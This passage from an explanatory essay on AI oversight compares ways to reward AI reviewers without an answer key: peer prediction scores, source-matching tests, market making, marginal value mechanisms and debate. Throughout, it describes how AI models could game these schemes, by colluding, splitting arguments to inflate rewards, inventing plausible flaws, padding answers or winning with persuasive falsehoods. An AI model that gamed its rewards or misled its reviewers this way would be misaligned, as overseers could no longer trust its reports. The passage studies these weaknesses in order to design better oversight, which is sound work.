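The simplest substitute for an answer key is to have experts spend much longer on a sample of the outputs and treat their verdicts as correct. A sample can be enough even when the company also wants to reward honest reports, because people have a reason to report honestly as long as someone might check (Lehmann, 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*).

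This assumes that the experts are right about the flaws everyone else missed, and even a few errors there can greatly distort the measured benefit. With assistant C, the reviewer correctly accepts 20 new flaws and wrongly withdraws 6 flags. If the experts overlooked 6 of those 20 flaws, they would be wrong about only 3% of the outputs, but 6 improvements would count as mistakes and C's measured benefit would fall from 7 points to 1.

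Asking more experts doesn't help if they all make the same error. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. It leaves open whether giving raters more time to reflect, or having them talk to each other, would improve the judgments used to train AI.

Later outcomes can show whether a reviewer was right without expert opinion. If a program crashes a month after a reviewer approved it, the reviewer missed something. But this works only if the outcome arrives in time and reveals the flaw. Lehmann describes cases where it fails, such as forecasts about the distant future and catastrophes after which no reward would matter. Policy advice is another, because nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done. Similarly, a company that never runs a rejected program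 won't learn whether it would have worked, so outcomes can reveal missed flaws but not false alarms.

### Why agreement can reward shared errors

When neither experts nor outcomes are available, a company can compare reports with each other. Lehmann describes an early example from 2004, a computer game that rewarded two players for giving an image the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of matching by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore encourages people to leave out what only they know.

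This is the wrong incentive for an assistant meant to add information. R agrees with the reviewer's unaided verdict on 94% of outputs and C agrees on only 70%, although C adds five times as much information.

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score a report by how well it helps to predict someone else's report. The two reports don't have to match. "Iberian lynx" is a good clue that another player will write "lynx", so the expert no longer loses by being specific. A common version of the score is

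score = log P(other report | this report) − log P(other report)

The average of this score over many tasks is the mutual information between the two reports. Adding noise to a report or leaving out detail can't increase it. Two reviewers who pass everything score zero, even though they agree perfectly.

But mutual information between reports differs from information about the truth. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows the difference with two noisy reports of a coin flip. The first row below applies that example to a set of outputs, half of them flawed, where two AI reviewers each misjudge 10% of the set. The other rows show what happens if the reviewers' errors are not independent.

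| Two AI reviewers | What each verdict reveals about the flaw | What the verdicts reveal about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Make independent errors | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Always make the same errors | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Both flag the longer half of the outputs, and length is unrelated to flaws | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The score understates what the reviewers know when their errors are independent and overstates it when they share errors. Two reviewers who know nothing useful can get a perfect score if they make the same errors. Shared errors are a concern for language models. As described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that two leading models' mistakes correlated more strongly with each other than with people's.

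### Language models that score each other

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, then estimates the probability of one answer with and without seeing a second answer. The second answer scores higher the more it helps the expert predict the first. The expert only has to predict what others will write, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

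In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well.

The scores' correlation with accuracy varied widely by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Stronger experts could also do worse. In a test on individual answers, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones.

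Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. An approximate version holds when prior beliefs differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied enough. "Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, which may be wrong. The proofs cover only cases where a single model deviates from honest reporting. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

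Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler test. They ask a language model whether two responses come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1

If the model recognises 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the others, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives a score of zero.

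Asking about the source worked better than asking the same model which response was better. On one set of news summaries, the AI judge preferred summaries containing invented conspiracy theories to human-written ones, even when it could see the article. On nine translation and summarisation tasks, the source test distinguished pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one unfaithful response with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77. On peer reviews, the task most like oversight, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

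### Information beyond the reviewer's notes

None of these scores takes account of what the reviewer already knew. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, come closer with a score called GEM-S, which measures how much a review of a paper helps to predict another review beyond what a synopsis of the paper reveals:

score = log P(other review | this review, synopsis) − log P(other review | synopsis)

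The choice of synopsis can change who appears most informative. When the synopsis was the paper's abstract, several AI models scored higher than human reviewers. When it also included the strengths and weaknesses the paper's authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. Much of the AI models' advantage apparently came from repeating what the authors had already stated.

A company could replace the synopsis with the reviewer's notes and use a second expert's independent review as the review to predict. The score would then estimate the conditional mutual information defined earlier, with the second expert's review in place of the truth. However, finding a flaw that the second expert also missed would add little or nothing to the assistant's score. The second expert must also work without AI. Xu and colleagues warn that if all the reviews came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the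 highest score.

Robertson runs the same model repeatedly instead of using a second reviewer. In one version, the model answers a task twice. If the answers don't match, the score is −1. If they do, the model answers other randomly chosen tasks until one of those answers matches the first, and the score is the number of extra answers minus 1. An answer therefore scores well if it recurs on the same task but is rare on others. The average score is a measure of how much the model's answers reveal about the task.

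This rewards consistency, so a model that always misreads a program in the same way could still score well. The number of runs the method may need also has no upper limit. Using fewer samples is hard in this area. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that no useful mutual information score has an unbiased estimate from a fixed sample of three or fewer pairs of reports.

There is also little evidence that peer prediction makes people more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding reports that nobody can verify and concluded that it was too early to recommend them for practical use, mainly because people struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay.

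### Hearing the other side first

The last substitute is the reviewer's own judgment after hearing more arguments. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version of this in *AI safety via market making*. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. One model predicts how likely the reviewer will finally be to answer yes.
2. A second model writes an argument meant to move the reviewer as far as possible from that prediction.
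3. The models repeat these steps, keeping the earlier arguments, until the prediction stops changing.

The second model is rewarded for changing the first model's prediction. A stable prediction suggests that no remaining argument would change the reviewer's mind much. The company would then use only the first model, which should predict what the reviewer would think after hearing everything relevant.

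Hubinger found that the idea resembled an older proposal by Katja Grace to reward a possible liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had objected that the liar could earn more by splitting the information into small pieces. For example, if the reward is the size of each change, moving someone's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 with a misleading point and then to 0.2 with its rebuttal earns 0.7, while giving both at once earns 0.1. Hubinger's solution is to train the arguing model to optimize only for its current step, and to check that it does.

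### Paying for marginal value

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend market making beyond yes-or-no questions. In their marginal value mechanism, copies of one AI model, all with the same information, contribute in turn. After each contribution, the reviewer records the decision they would make at that point. The process ends when the next copy expects to earn nothing by adding more. The reviewer then uses everything they have heard to judge how much each contribution improved the decision:

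reward = expected value of the decision after the contribution − expected value of the decision before it − price of the contribution

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a program is flawed. An AI points out a suspicious line, and the probability rises to 0.6. A second copy explains why the line is harmless, and it falls to 0.2. If the decision is which probability to report, we can score it by the natural log of the probability given to the truth. Under the final belief of 0.2, the rewards are:

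first point: 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.31

rebuttal: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) = +0.33

This matches the paper's definition with prices set to zero, and the paper uses the same log score in one of its examples. The first point changed the reviewer's belief a lot but still received a negative reward. If the reviewer had scored it immediately, under the belief of 0.6, the reward would have been +0.19.

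The two rewards add up to about 0.03, the same as the reward for a single contribution that moves the reviewer straight from 0.3 to 0.2. Splitting information into pieces therefore doesn't increase the total if the final belief is the same. A contribution that only repeats what the reviewer knows should leave the decision unchanged and earn nothing. If the reviewer's final beliefs were accurate, the average total would equal the realised benefit.

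*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the same kind of score to people who report probabilities one after another. The process stops at random, and the final report is used to judge the earlier ones. Most people earn a reward based on how much they improved on the previous report. The last few get a flat fee because too little new information arrives after them to judge their reports fairly.

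Their proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that people have a common prior and that their evidence is independent once we know the truth. Copies of one model would often break the second assumption. The earlier example of a program whose two parts must use the same units would also break it, because each part's unit is informative only in combination with the other's.

### What the equilibrium result promises

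Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analyse what happens if every copy correctly anticipates how later copies will respond. In equilibrium, the first copy makes a contribution that no later copy would gain by adding to, given the replies that would follow, so every later copy stays silent. Among the contributions that meet this condition, the first copy chooses the one the reviewer would value most on seeing it.

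In the small case, the first copy would predict the rebuttal, so it wouldn't mention the suspicious line alone. It would do better to also explain why the line is harmless, or to find a different point.

The result assumes that the reviewer updates beliefs perfectly and shares a common prior with the AI. It also requires that the number of contributions have no fixed limit, since a known group of copies could otherwise collude to increase their total reward. If they persuaded the reviewer to move from 0.3 to 0.99, they would earn about 1.14 between them, whether or not the program was flawed. But another copy would earn about 2.6 if it could bring the reviewer back to 0.3, giving it a strong incentive to break up the scheme.

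Even under these assumptions, the best information may go unstated. In the paper's example, a correct point has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make, and answering it takes far more effort than the reward would justify. The first copy expects to lose the exchange, so it never makes the point. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can't exceed the effort needed to defend the correct answer, but they have not done so.

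Little practical evidence supports these proposals. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a toy version and found that openly available models could play the roles, but left out the training and did not test whether the method worked.

### If the final belief is wrong

The reviewer's final belief determines every reward, so a persuasive falsehood at the end can distort all of them. Suppose the program in the small case was flawed. The first point would be worth +0.69 and the rebuttal −1.10 if scored against the truth. The mechanism would still give the first point −0.31 and the rebuttal +0.33, and training on these rewards would make the AI better at explaining away real bugs.

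Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a remedy, Hubinger proposes cross-examination, in which the arguing model can question a saved copy of its earlier self and inspect its internal workings. If this reliably exposed lies, they would have no lasting effect on the reviewer, and the model would learn not to tell them. This is a hope about future tools and has not been demonstrated.

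AISI cautions that in early debate experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments with flaws that were hard to find. Cross-examination was designed to prevent the first tactic, but more recent human experiments haven't used it. A newer form of debate is meant to deal with hidden flaws under some conditions, but AISI says nobody has tested it with people.

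A company could at least test reviewers' final beliefs on outputs with planted flaws. If further argument often moves reviewers away from the truth on those outputs, the company shouldn't use their final beliefs as a substitute for an answer key elsewhere.

### If reviewers get tired

A long exchange takes time to read, and a tired reviewer may accept the last argument by default. Reviewers also make mistakes that the theory rules out. If they double-count repeated evidence, as the radiologists described earlier seemed to do, an AI could earn rewards by making the same point in different words.

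In theory, the exchange should become short, because in equilibrium only the first copy contributes. With market making, the reviewer might not need to read the arguments at all once the first model can predict their effect. But both points apply only after training, which would still require people to judge many long exchanges.

The price in the marginal value mechanism can also include the reviewer's time. If reading a contribution takes time worth 0.05, a contribution that improves the decision by only 0.03 isn't worth making. But the same price can also deter a useful rebuttal. The rebuttal in the small case earned 0.33, so no copy would offer it at a price of 0.4. The reviewer would then remain at 0.6, and the misleading first point would still earn +0.19, minus its own price.

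### If the assistant invents new points

Rewarding an assistant for its novelty rate would be a mistake, because the easiest way to produce a new point is to make one up. If C added 60 invented flaws to its 60 real ones, its novelty rate would rise from 50% to 75%. Without an answer key, annotators often can't recognise the invented flaws and remove them.

The marginal value mechanism handles trivial points well, since a point that doesn't improve the decision earns nothing and still costs money. It handles invented points less well because they lose money only if another copy can refute them at a profit. The most dangerous ones are therefore plausible claims that take hours to check.

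Scoring by agreement discourages random inventions, because other reports are unlikely to contain them, but it also gives little credit for a real flaw that only the assistant found. Robertson and Koyejo warn that an AI could also raise its score by padding its response with as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not anyone needs it. They did not test this strategy, but they suggest adding limits suited to the task or separate quality checks.

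Some simpler tricks seem to fail. When Xu and colleagues added the same meaningless sentences to every review, scores from a GPT-4o judge rose but GEM-S scores did not.
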